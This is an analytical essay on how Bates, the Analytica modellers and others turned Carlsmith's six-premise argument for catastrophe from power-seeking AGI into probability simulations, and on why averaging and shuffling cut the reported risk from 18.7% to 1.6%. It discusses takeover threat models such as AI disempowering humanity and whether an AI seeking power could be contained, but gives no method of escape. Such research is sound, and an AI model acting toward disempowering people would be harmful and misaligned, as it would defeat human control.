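The last two figures come from the PDF of the essay that Open Philanthropy hosts. In it, Bates put about 38% of the forecasts in his lowest risk category and about 13% between that category and 3%. Readers discussing the essay online quoted slightly different shares, including 33.2% of forecasts below 1% and 7.6% above 35%. The PDF calls the 1.6% a "geometric mean", which Bates changed to "geometric mean of odds" on the forum after a reader found the wording confusing. The 1.6% is a close approximation, because his computer couldn't take the 5,000th root that he thought the calculation required. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would have avoided the problem.

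The estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6% largely because a very low probability for one premise can make the whole product low, and a high probability for another premise can't offset it.

The choice of average also mattered for the contest. A risk of 1.6% is below the 3% threshold for the $1.5 million prize. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts, 9.65%, would have been too close to the Future Fund's 15% to win even the smaller prize, which had a 7% threshold. Bates mildly preferred the geometric mean of odds, but he didn't want readers to focus on any single figure.

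The 1.6% is also not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. Bates's figure assumes that AGI exists and sets no deadline for catastrophe. A closer comparison is 7.9%, the product of Carlsmith's last five probabilities, which is his probability of catastrophe by 2070 if it becomes possible to build APS systems. Bates's result is about a fifth of that, even though his version allows more time for a catastrophe and his respondents gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for most of the steps the two models share.

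#### What a "low-risk world" means here

Bates most wanted readers to remember that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The simulation shows only that about half of the random combinations of the respondents' answers multiply to less than 3%. Bates's conclusion also requires assuming that the true probability of each step is equally likely to be any of the respondents' answers, and that knowing the true probability of one step wouldn't change our estimates of the others. These are strong assumptions about where the uncertainty comes from, although Bates presented them as a way of taking uncertainty seriously.

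He pointed out that a pessimist could describe the same results differently. If most combinations give a low risk and the arithmetic mean is still near 10%, some combinations must give a very high risk. If we learned that we don't live in a low-risk world, our estimate of the risk should then rise well above that mean.

Bates also compared the "safe" forecasts, with a risk below 3%, with the "dangerous" ones, with a risk above 35%, to see which questions separated them. The answers on incentives were similar in both groups. The most informative factors were whether the probability of avoiding deliberate misuse was below about 60% and whether the probability of disempowerment was below about 50%. Because the misuse question concerns a different kind of disaster, he recommended studying disempowerment first, especially whether humans could contain an AI that had started to take power.

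Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A product of probabilities can't be higher than its lowest factor, so a forecast above 35% can't include any answer below 35%. Bates noted, for example, that almost no dangerous forecasts had an answer of 20% or less on alignment difficulty, but in fact none could have. This part of the pattern shows how the model works, but it isn't evidence about how hard alignment is or which research would settle the question.

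### Checking the result

Bates tested whether the low figure depended on his data or on a mistake in his spreadsheet. When he used only the 14 experts, the share of forecasts below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%, which is still a large share. The geometric mean of odds was higher than in the main analysis, as expected from a more worried group.

Bates got a similar share from an adjusted set of answers by Carlsmith and his reviewers. To make these fit the Future Fund's question, he set the first premise to 100% and multiplied the odds on the others by 1.5, which turns 40% into 50% and 80% into about 86%. The adjusted answers gave an overall risk that matched the Future Fund's 15%, but Bates called the adjustment completely ad hoc. It also leaves very low answers very low. An answer of 0.1%, like Thorstad's on alignment difficulty, becomes only 0.15%, so this check was unlikely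 to remove the lower end of the distribution.

Bates said that he could easily have called this the main analysis afterwards and presented the two sets of survey results as confirmation from either side. He refused because he had committed to using the full survey before he knew the outcome.

He then ran the reviewers' original answers without adjustment, including their estimates for the first premise and the 2070 deadline. Low forecasts again greatly outnumbered high ones. The flaws in his survey are therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern, although this result doesn't settle which average to use.

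In another check, Bates made 20 versions of each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, all within 1% of the original, and shuffled them. As expected, the forecasts almost exactly matched the result from Carlsmith's single numbers. Much lower forecasts would have meant the spreadsheet had an error. The method therefore produces a low figure only when the answers vary substantially, but this check doesn't show whether the method's assumptions are right.

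The last check shortened the argument to four steps. Bates reasoned that permanent disempowerment might be almost the same as an existential catastrophe, and that any AGI in real-world use might automatically gain access to powerful resources, so he merged the related questions. Forecasts of around one in a million disappeared because a forecast could no longer combine six low answers. Fewer forecasts fell in the lowest range overall, but the geometric mean of odds barely changed.

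This was the only check that relaxed the assumption of unrelated answers, and it did so only within two merged questions, by keeping each respondent's answers to them together. It therefore left out the wider correlations that Carlsmith had warned about.

### Limits and advice to funders

Bates said one of the essay's main weaknesses was its assumption that the answers to the questions are unrelated. He called the method "incredibly brittle" if the steps are connected. One of his examples was whole-brain emulation, or copying a human brain into software. If this were the best route to AGI, AGI might arrive with human values already in place, so the probability of alignment problems would depend on how people had built it. Drawing the answer to each question separately can't account for this. Bates tried to find a fix and thought one was possible, but said it needed a better statistician than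 him.

He also admitted that a survey of people interested in AI risk measures what those people believe, so if they are all too worried, or not worried enough, his 1.6% is wrong in the same direction. He had found only one model to work with, and it follows a single AGI, as if containing the first dangerous system would be enough. In reality, people might have to contain many in succession. He planned to discuss such alternatives in a second essay.

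Bates didn't think 1.6% was reassuring, even if it was accurate. If a doctor told him that donating bone marrow to save a stranger carried a 1.6% risk of death, he would have to think very hard before agreeing. He wrote that most work to reduce AI risk that was worth paying for before his essay would still be worth paying for afterwards.

He advised funders to stop planning for a middling risk that may not exist, and instead prepare one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk world. In a high-risk world, it might make sense to give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to keep control of it. In a low-risk world, governments could treat AGI more like natural pandemics, mostly trusting one another to behave responsibly and spending heavily if something went wrong. He thought finding out which world we are in could be worth trillions of dollars, because it might avoid building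 unnecessary defences.

Bates therefore wanted funders to pay for more research on individual steps, especially containment, and on alternative models of how catastrophe might happen. His call for alternative models holds up well even for readers who reject the 1.6%, since he had found only one model to analyse. The case for separate strategies depends more on his interpretation. If a funder's best estimate is 10% and no research before AGI arrives could move it much, the funder has to act on 10%, however widely other people's estimates vary. Research is worth trillions only if it can show in time which of the two kinds of world we are in.

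In the PDF, Bates wrote that the actual risk of AI catastrophe was almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts thought, a claim he called "extremely striking". After a reader objected, he narrowed the claim on the forum to catastrophes caused by out-of-control AGI, because his model didn't cover other kinds.

### The prize

The Future Fund never properly judged the essay, because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the prize announcement that payment was very unlikely.

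Open Philanthropy then organised a smaller contest. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition. The new contest offered $225,000 across six prizes and kept nearly the same question about losing control of AGI. Work first posted after 23 September 2022 was eligible, so people could enter what they had written for the original contest.

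Bates's essay won one of the two $25,000 third prizes, out of 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges didn't endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries. They sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they disagreed with, because it made the disagreement easier to discuss. Schukraft also said that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

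The judges didn't publish their opinion of Bates's method or his 1.6%. When readers asked whether the contest had made Open Philanthropy less worried about AI, Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of views and that the winning entries, taken together, hadn't changed the judges' minds very much. The contest had asked for the best challenges to their existing view, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than they were.

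## What did other spreadsheet, Analytica and Squiggle versions find?

Bates got his 1.6% by shuffling survey respondents' exact answers. In 2023 another group fitted smooth curves to the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers and found a median risk of about 1%. Bates also built a second spreadsheet in which the order of events matters, which lowered the estimated risk by about a third. There are few other models of the argument. The only Squiggle code related to the debate seems to be a three-line fragment in a comment, and most later simulations model something other than the six premises.

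### The Analytica model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument. It came out of MTAIR (Modelling Transformative AI Risk), a project that turns arguments about AI into explicit models. The modellers used Analytica, a program that shows a calculation as a diagram of linked boxes, and put the model online so that people could enter their own probabilities. They hoped it would help people who disagree about AI find the step they disagree on. Their precedent was a long dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan.

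The article lists seven conditions for catastrophe, because it separates the deployment of dangerous systems from the damage they do. The model itself still takes six probabilities. A user can type them in, borrow them from Carlsmith or a reviewer, or use the reviewers' median answer to each premise. (The article also shows a risk of 0.37%, but this is only the output for one sample setting of the sliders.)

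#### Turning answers into curves

The next step is to add a spread around each probability. The modellers call this spread "meta-uncertainty", because it describes uncertainty about a number that is already a probability. They used a logit-normal distribution, which works in three steps:

1. Turn each reviewer's answer into odds and take the natural logarithm. An answer of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.4 and 20% becomes −1.4.
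2. Draw a bell curve on this new scale. Its centre is the reviewers' median answer, and its width matches how much their answers vary.
3. Pick values from the bell curve and turn them back into probabilities, which always fall between 0 and 1.

For example, a curve with a median of 50% and a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale puts about two-thirds of its values between 12% and 88%.

Bates's shuffling can only return answers that somebody gave. A fitted curve also covers values between and beyond those answers, which makes it sensitive to outliers. Leaving out Levinstein, whose review came late, nine reviewers used Carlsmith's premises and gave exact figures. Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty is −6.9 on the log-odds scale, while the other eight answers lie between −1.7 and 1.4. Including his answer raises the standard deviation from about 1.1 to 2.6.

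The bell curve is symmetrical, so this one very low answer also produces more very high values. With a median of 50% and a standard deviation of 2.6, about 13% of the draws for alignment difficulty are below 5% and another 13% are above 95%, though none of the nine reviewers gave more than 80%. With the narrower standard deviation around the same median, each share would be under 1%.

The fitted curve for feasibility is almost flat, so nearly all probabilities are about equally likely, while the curve for the last premise is concentrated near 100%.

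#### Where the 9.15% comes from

The article gives a "median among the reviewers" of 9.15% before any spread is added. This is almost certainly the product of the reviewers' median answers to the six premises, rather than the median of their own estimates of the overall risk. For the nine reviewers above, the median answers are 65%, 80%, 50%, 63%, 64% and 87.5%, which multiply to 9.17%. The small difference may come from rounding in the published answers.

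The reviewers' own totals are much lower. Eight of the nine answered all six questions, and multiplying each reviewer's six answers together gives a median of about 2.9%. Good Judgment's figures had a similar gap.

#### What the model gives with the spread added

When the model samples values from the fitted curves and multiplies them, about half of the resulting risks are below 1%. A tenth are above 15% according to one passage of the article, or 17% according to another, and about 5% are above 27%. The difference between 15% and 17% is small enough to come from sampling noise or from reading values off a graph.

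The article describes these shares as the chance that "an expert" would hold such a view. That isn't quite right, because the model draws each premise separately, and the reviewers' own overall estimates look different:

| Overall risk | Share of the model's results | Share of the twelve reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1% | About 50% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Above 15% to 17% | About 10% | 3 of 12 (25%) |
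| Above 27% | About 5% | 3 of 12 (25%) |

Twelve people are too few for exact comparisons, and two of the three highest estimates, from Kokotajlo and Soares, aren't simple products of answers to the six premises. Even so, the model produces very low risk estimates more often than the reviewers did, and high ones far less often. Its curve shows reasonably well what happens when the reviewers' answers are recombined at random, but it represents their actual views poorly.

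A second experiment uses Carlsmith's six numbers without the reviewers' medians. The user widens the spread around all six by the same amount on the log-odds scale. With no spread, the risk is Carlsmith's 5%. As the spread grows, the median risk falls to about 0.75% at the edge of the graph and continues to fall beyond it. Even the 75th percentile, the value that three-quarters of the simulated risks fall below, eventually drops.

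This experiment holds the median of each premise fixed, not its mean. The choice matters most for premises near 100%, where values can fall much further below the median than they can rise above it. Giving Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale leaves its median at 95% but lowers its mean to about 86%.

At the theoretical extreme, each premise becomes a coin flip between almost 0% and almost 100%, whatever its starting value. All six would then be near 100% in only one round out of 64, and the mean risk would be 1.6% instead of 5.1%. The modellers plotted a range far short of this extreme, and the mean falls only slightly within it. When they held the means fixed, they couldn't see a difference in the graph. They don't take the fall in the median as a sign that the world is safer, and they point out that in a model where survival needs six successes,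 the same spread would make the outlook seem worse.

#### Adding outside-view arguments

The Analytica model lets users combine Carlsmith's "inside view", which breaks the outcome into causes and steps, with an "outside view", which is based on how similar cases usually turn out.

The article discusses five such classes. One is new species, which often displace established ones, so treating advanced AI as a new species makes the risk look higher. Another is the track record of arguments that humanity would go extinct, many of which looked detailed and convincing but proved wrong. The others are the prior odds of living in the most important century in history, the accuracy of past futurists, and the accuracy of past predictions that some technology would transform society.

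The modellers suggest that predictions of disaster might often be wrong because of what they call "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. A warning that something will happen *unless* people act can then turn into a prediction that it will happen.

Users rate the risk these arguments imply from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe), then set the weights. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so giving Carlsmith's argument a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much. Within that argument, users can also give some reviewers more weight than others. If the model takes an ordinary weighted average, an inside view of 5% and an outside view of 1% combine to 4% with weights of 3 to 1, and to 3% with equal weights. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside view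 more influence than it has by default.

Adding a sceptical outside view usefully makes a vague doubt explicit, but it can also count that doubt twice. Carlsmith had already tried to lower his probabilities because specific visions of the future tend to be wrong, so adding the outside view to his numbers discounts them again for much the same reason.

The workshop participants also had trouble with the premises themselves. They found that "alignment is hard" doesn't rule out safe APS systems existing alongside dangerous ones, and safe systems might help with defence. Premise four therefore has to cover very different worlds, including ones where safe systems are already providing defence, ones where earlier accidents have provoked a strong response, and ones where a dangerous system appears too suddenly for any response. Several participants wanted to split premise three into one question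 about whether anyone builds misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. These problems concern the structure of the argument, so changing the spread around a probability doesn't help with them.

### Bates's race against time

In a second essay, also entered in Open Philanthropy's contest, Bates argued that people who study AI risk put a great deal of effort into refining probabilities and very little into how the probabilities fit together. He had seen the same habit when teaching people to build models in health economics.

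He compared Carlsmith's argument to a hurdles race with one runner, the AI. Each premise is a hurdle, and if the runner clears them all, humanity is lost. But in a real race, it matters who finishes first. If a pandemic wipes out humanity in 2050, an AI can't do so in 2060. If researchers completely solve alignment in 2050, the AI runner never finishes.

The new spreadsheet has three runners:

- **Out-of-control AI** follows steps taken from Carlsmith's model, except that somebody always invents AGI by 2070.
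- **Alignment** finishes when researchers find a solution so complete that the risk of losing control falls to zero.
- **Unrelated catastrophe** covers other disasters. A permanent totalitarian government could take over at any time from now. A natural disaster or an engineered pandemic counts only after the invention of AGI, since the model assumes that humanity gets that far. There is also a single test for whether somebody deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe.

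The AI and alignment dates come from the survey Bates used for his first essay, and the risks of other disasters come from published estimates. The spreadsheet picks dates at random from the respondents' answers and works out which comes first, repeating this thousands of times. Bates kept the probability of clearing each hurdle fixed at the respondents' mean, so that any change in the result would come from the timing.

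The model gives a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI without timing and 6.7% with it. Both figures are arithmetic means, so they are comparable to the 9.65% mean in Bates's first essay, not to his 1.6%.

#### Why timing lowers the risk

The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only these medians would always have alignment solved a few years after the catastrophe. But the respondents' dates varied widely, and alignment comes first in many of the random pairs.

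Three made-up respondents show the effect. They expect an AI catastrophe, if there is one, in 2040, 2055 and 2090, and a solution to alignment in 2045, 2060 and 2070. The medians are 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, so by the medians catastrophe comes first. If the dates are shuffled, there are nine possible pairs, and the solution comes before the catastrophe in four of them, one with the 2055 catastrophe and three with the 2090 one.

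In Bates's model, the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% means that something else happens first in about 32% of the simulation runs that would otherwise have ended in an AI catastrophe. That is sometimes successful alignment, but Bates noted that quite a lot of the risk had moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war or totalitarian rule, so humanity's chances improve by less than 3.1 percentage points.

The example also shows a problem with drawing the two dates separately. If each made-up respondent keeps their own pair of dates, alignment comes first in only one case in three, not four in nine. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly may also expect alignment research to take a long time, and separate draws lose that connection. About 20% of Bates's real respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe, with a few more almost tied. This is less than the 32% of averted AI catastrophes in the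 model, although the unrelated disasters must account for some of the difference.

The respondents may have already accounted for timing. Someone who gave a 57% chance that AGI would disempower humanity could have chosen that number partly because alignment might be solved first. The race would then lower the risk estimate a second time for the same reason. The survey didn't tell respondents to ignore that possibility, so the 6.7% could be too low even if the dates are reasonable.

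#### What the extra structure allows

Bates's model includes dates, so it can be used to estimate how delaying AGI affects risk, unlike a plain product of probabilities. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 in his model roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, because researchers had longer to work on alignment. Bates calculated that each year of delay adds about 0.1% to the chance of a good future, but said he didn't trust the model enough for that kind of judgement.

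This result depends on alignment being solved by a certain date regardless of when AGI arrives. Bates admitted that money or expertise might limit progress more than time does, and that governments might speed up or slow down research as the danger became clearer. If most useful alignment work requires access to very advanced systems, delaying those systems would also delay the work, and the benefit would shrink.

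Bates also doubted that alignment would be one event that removes all the risk. In an exploratory version, humanity could also succeed by developing a reliable test for misaligned systems before giving them any power, since governments might then ban the ones that failed. This change lowered the risk considerably further, but he left it out of his main results because he didn't feel he understood the technical side well enough.

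He was careful not to call the second model better than Carlsmith's. It is more complicated, and it makes specific assumptions where Carlsmith's is vague enough to avoid being wrong. The essay shows that one reasonable change in structure can move the answer by a third. It is much weaker evidence that the true risk is 6.7%, since another reasonable change could move the estimate back.

### Squiggle

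Squiggle is a small programming language for estimation. Its variables can hold distributions, and multiplying two variables multiplies their distributions, so the six-premise argument can be written in a few lines. Nobody seems to have published such a program.

There is a fragment in the discussion under *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. A commenter named Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation, wanted to show that the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means grows when uncertain quantities are multiplied. He imagined two quantities, each with expert estimates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. His code gives each a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and multiplies the two. He reported that the arithmetic mean of the product was about twice the geometric mean.

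Ross gets the direction of the effect right but its size wrong, because he measured the spread of the estimates in powers of ten, while Squiggle's function takes natural logarithms. His curves are therefore much too narrow, and correcting them makes his point considerably stronger. If the three estimates are treated as equally likely probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean of the product is about 14 times the geometric mean.

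#### A six-premise program

The illustrative program below uses Carlsmith's numbers. It uses the beta distribution, which is listed in Squiggle's early documentation, because it only produces values between 0 and 1.

```
feasible       = beta(6.5, 3.5)   // averages 65%
incentives     = beta(8, 2)       // averages 80%
hardAlignment  = beta(4, 6)       // averages 40%
greatHarm      = beta(6.5, 3.5)   // averages 65%
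disempowerment = beta(4, 6)       // averages 40%
catastrophe    = beta(9.5, 0.5)   // averages 95%

risk = feasible * incentives * hardAlignment
       * greatHarm * disempowerment * catastrophe

mean(risk)
```

The average of beta(a, b) is a / (a + b), so beta(4, 6) averages 40%. Larger values of a and b make the distribution narrower. The two premises at 40% have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, far less than the disagreement among the reviewers.

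The mean risk is 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's product, and the median is about 4.3%. Dividing the parameters of every beta distribution by five, so that beta(4, 6) becomes beta(0.8, 1.2), widens the distributions but keeps their averages. The mean risk stays the same, but the median drops to about 2%. An analyst could therefore report 5% or 2% from the same program without changing the average of any premise.

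#### The trap in "0.4 to 0.9"

Squiggle has a more convenient way to write a range, and it is the one most people would try first. Someone who thinks the probability of premise one is probably between 40% and 90% could write:

```
feasible = 0.4 to 0.9
```

According to Squiggle's documentation, "to" creates a lognormal distribution with a 90% chance of falling between the two numbers. This suits quantities such as costs or populations, which can't be negative but have no fixed upper limit. A probability can't exceed 1, but with the range 0.4 to 0.9, about 1.9% of the draws do.

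Impossible probabilities, those above 1, are more common when the range is close to 100%. For a range of 0.8 to 0.99, about 3.6% of draws are above 1. The chance of getting at least one also grows with the number of premises. If all six premises used a range of 0.4 to 0.9, about 11% of rounds would include an impossible probability. The analyst could easily miss this, because the other five factors would usually bring the final product below 1.

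One fix is to cut off the top of the distribution:

```
feasible = truncate(0.4 to 0.9, 0, 1)
```

The Squiggle code change *Added truncate for SampleSet distribution* includes a test that the remaining part of the distribution still adds up to 100% after a cut. Truncation removes the impossible values but leaves a curve that stops abruptly at 1. A beta distribution is usually a better choice for a probability, and a logit-normal, as in the Analytica model, also stays between 0 and 1.

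### Later simulations

The most direct successor to the Analytica model is *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), a thesis that tries to automate much of what MTAIR did by hand. It aims to extract the claims and probabilities from a written argument and turn them into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading into it. Carlsmith's report is its main complex test case.

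For a simple chain of premises, a Bayesian network does the same multiplication as Carlsmith. It is more useful when several premises share a cause. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that premises three and five each have an 80% chance of holding if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives 25%. The network calculates the two cases separately and gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 34%. Someone who answered Carlsmith's conditional question correctly would also get 34%, because they would put premise five at 68% given premise three. The network calculates that dependence from the shared cause, which the earlier simulations could not represent.

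The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* also attributes the wrong probabilities to Carlsmith. It lists 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, for a total of about 5%, though these multiply to 6.4%. It also words several of his premises differently. An automated method would need to catch such mistakes before its output could be compared with Carlsmith's estimate.

Another simulation, a project for an introductory AI safety course, uses weighted scores instead of a chain of premises. It adds up the scores for an AI model's dangerous abilities, subtracts the scores for the safety measures around it, and converts the difference into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The ability scores came from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0, which Google has long since replaced, and the author chose the safety scores herself. Across 10,000 rounds, the median risk of losing control was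 about 1 in 60 million. With much higher ability scores and the same safety measures, it was 14.5%.

These results depend heavily on the steepness of the curve, which the author also chose. With the usual formula for such a curve, doubling the steepness squares the odds. The first result would become roughly 1 in 4 quadrillion and the second 2.8%, with no new information about AI. The model can show which scores matter most under its own assumptions, but its probabilities mean little until someone can set the curve from evidence.

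EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* is more like Bates's race. The research group simulates how the ability to oversee AI changes as AI systems improve, and asks whether people can keep control. It presents the model as a proof of concept for part of an early warning system. The model doesn't estimate Carlsmith's premises, so its results can't confirm or correct his 5%.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that experts' probabilities of catastrophe are mostly best guesses because there is so little evidence to base them on, and that policymakers can ask for other expressions of uncertainty instead of single probabilities. The Analytica modellers had responded to the same lack of evidence by assigning probabilities to their probability estimates.

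## Why did the reported figure fall so far?

Suppose a catastrophe needs two premises to hold, and the probability of each is either 10% or 90%, with an even chance of either. The two are unrelated, so there are four equally likely combinations:

| First premise | Second premise | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The arithmetic mean of the four products is 25%, the median is 9% and the geometric mean of odds is 12.5%.

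Each premise averages 50%, so multiplying the two averages and ignoring the spread also gives 25%, exactly the mean of the four products. But three of the four products are below 25%, and the fourth is far above it. Allowing for uncertainty therefore appears to cut the risk from 25% to 9% if an analyst reports the median, but the mean stays the same.

The gap between the mean and the median grows with the number of premises. With six premises of this kind, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%, about 21 times lower.

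### The mean and the covariance

A short formula gives the mean of a product:

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

E[x] is the mean of x over all the draws. The last term, the covariance, is positive if x and y tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are unrelated. When a simulation draws each premise separately, as Bates's shuffled forecasts and the Analytica model do, the covariance is zero apart from sampling noise, so the mean of the product is the product of the means. This holds for any number of premises, whatever the shapes of their distributions.

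If the two premises in the example are perfectly correlated, so that both are 10% or both are 90%, their product is either 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41%. The covariance adds 16 percentage points. If the premises always moved in opposite directions, the product would always be 9%. Each premise averages 50% in every case.

Correlation matters even more in a longer chain. If six premises are equally likely to be all 10% or all 90%, their mean product is 26.6%, compared with 1.6% if they vary independently.

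The covariance in the formula measures the tendency of people who give a high conditional probability for one premise to give high ones for the others. Carlsmith's conditional questions account for a different kind of correlation, in which one event makes another more likely, so they don't remove this tendency.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* explains its low result with a different example. Six steps at 60% multiply to about 5%. If the first four draws are 60% and the fifth is 10%, the running product is 1.3%, and even a sixth draw of 100% can't raise it. Bates argued that high and low draws in a chain of probabilities don't cancel out the way a good Tuesday at a factory can make up for a bad Monday.

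He is right about a single round, but across many rounds the high and low draws do cancel out in the mean. Suppose the first four draws are always 60%, which multiply to 13%, and the fifth is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, so it still averages 60%. Half the rounds end at 2.6% and half at 13%. Their mean is 7.8%, the same as five draws of 60% would give.

Bates thought it "mathematically inevitable" that the AI risk community was overestimating the danger, if the argument really is a chain of weighted coin tosses. The arithmetic shows only that when the inputs vary a lot, a typical product will be well below the mean product, though the mean can stay the same.

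### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Most of the fall in Bates's survey from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changes in how he averaged. Spreading out the inputs doesn't explain the fall if it leaves the mean unchanged.

| Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the arithmetic mean for each question, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Shuffle the answers into 5,000 forecasts, then take their arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
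| Take the geometric mean of odds of the same 5,000 forecasts | 1.6% |

The second row comes from the discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader pointed out that, with enough draws, the mean of the shuffled forecasts had to approach the product of the six arithmetic means, so no simulation was needed to find it. Bates multiplied the six means and got 9.74%. He attributed the small difference from 9.65% to some missing survey answers, though chance alone could also explain it.

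The estimate has therefore nearly halved before any random drawing starts. This drop happens because the geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers close to 100%. Bates preferred it for that reason, since 99% and 99.99% have nearly the same effect on an arithmetic mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50%, 99% and 99.99% is 83%, while the geometric mean of odds is 99%.

All six questions in the survey had averages above 50%, and some respondents were almost certain. Switching to the arithmetic mean lowers the average for a typical question by about a tenth, and six such reductions cut the product nearly in half.

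The second drop, from 9.65% to 1.6%, comes from summarizing the same forecasts with the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of the odds, so it depends on how many times smaller one forecast is than another. If ten forecasts are all 10% and one changes to one in a million, the arithmetic mean falls to 9%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 3.4%.

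To bring it back up to 10%, another forecast would have to rise to 99.99%. Forecasts that high are very rare in a chain of six steps, because they require six answers of about 99.999%. Answering 99% to every question gives only 94%. Very low forecasts are easier to reach, since six answers of 10% are enough to produce a forecast of one in a million.

The same kind of average therefore widens the gap between the two figures. It gives a higher number than the arithmetic mean for single questions, where most answers are high, and a lower one for the products, most of which are low. When another reader asked why the two figures were so different, Bates admitted that it was "a tiny bit naughty" to average each question and then multiply the averages. He had done so because he thought everyone else implicitly worked that way, and he wanted to show the discrepancy it caused.

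The survey's figure does not fall when the comparison uses arithmetic means throughout. It is 9.7% both before and after the simulation.

### Mixing answers from different people

Shuffling also affects the result by itself, because it breaks up each person's set of answers. One forum reader illustrated this with two imaginary people. The first gives all six steps 10%, for an overall risk of one in a million. The second gives them all 99%, for an overall risk of 94%. Only two of the 64 possible combinations of their answers match what either person believes.

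| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The reader thought that people who disagree this much probably have different worldviews. Shuffling instead treats their disagreements on the six steps as independent, as if each person were probably right about some steps and wrong about others. The reader added that if the second person turned out to be wrong about the first step, we should also trust her less on the other five.

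Another reader suggested a simple test. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, it shouldn't matter whether you multiply one person's six answers or six answers from different people. The two sets of products should look about the same. Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers and reported the averages:

| 42 survey respondents | Each person's answers kept together | Answers shuffled |
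| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Shuffling reduces the mean by 44% and the geometric mean of odds by about 30%. Bates described this as a possible error of about 50%, which he didn't consider a "showstopper" when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of a rough estimate, but the error isn't random, since it lowers both averages. The mean falls by nearly eight percentage points, which is about half of the Future Fund's whole estimate.

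Some of the difference could be chance, since 42 people is a small sample. But the published answers of Carlsmith's reviewers follow the same pattern. Nine reviewers gave an exact figure for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's own six answers gives a mean of 11.2%, while shuffling the answers between reviewers before multiplying gives a mean of 5.6%. The geometric mean of odds is about 1.3% either way.

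#### Why the geometric mean barely notices correlation

If Bates had used a plain geometric mean of probabilities, shuffling would have made no difference, however strongly the answers were correlated. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on which numbers you pair up. Using odds adds some sensitivity to shuffling, but mainly for high-risk forecasts, because odds and probabilities are almost the same at low risks.

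This weakens one of Bates's replies about correlation. He cited his check with a shortened model, where keeping each respondent's answers to the merged questions together barely changed the geometric mean of odds. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* explains that a respondent with one low and one high answer to a merged pair now had a low answer to the combined question, so low draws became more common for those steps.

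But a plain geometric mean would have stayed the same whatever the answers were, apart from sampling noise, and the geometric mean of odds stays close to it when most forecasts are low. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether correlation matters. The share of very low-risk forecasts is more informative, and it fell when he merged the questions.

#### How correlated were the answers?

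Bates also posted a table of the correlations between answers to each pair of questions. He found more correlation than he would expect by chance, but thought most of it involved the question about alignment. More correlations were positive than negative, which he took as some evidence that people's answers reflect a general optimism or pessimism. He still considered independence a reasonable assumption because he didn't think correlations of this size would change his main conclusion.

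A reader objected that, since the model multiplies its inputs, Bates should have calculated the correlations between the logarithms of the probabilities. This matters for low probabilities, because going from 10% to 1% is a change of only nine percentage points but cuts the product to a tenth.

In the same discussion, Bates counted how many respondents had given answers below 10%:

| Answers below 10% | Respondents |
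| --- | --- |
| None | 32 |
| One | 5 |
| Two | 2 |
| Three | 2 |
| Four | 1 |

All 19 low answers came from ten people. If those answers had been scattered at random, about 16 people would have given at least one, and most likely nobody would have given three or more, but three people did. Bates acknowledged that this looked like some "optimism bias" across individual people's answers, but not enough to overturn his finding that low-risk worlds outnumber high-risk ones.

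The count also shows why shuffling lowers the mean. One answer below 10% is enough to bring a forecast below 10%, so a person's second or third low answer doesn't add another low forecast. Shuffling spreads those extra low answers over other forecasts. Only 24% of respondents gave an answer below 10%, but at least 37% of shuffled forecasts would be expected to contain one.

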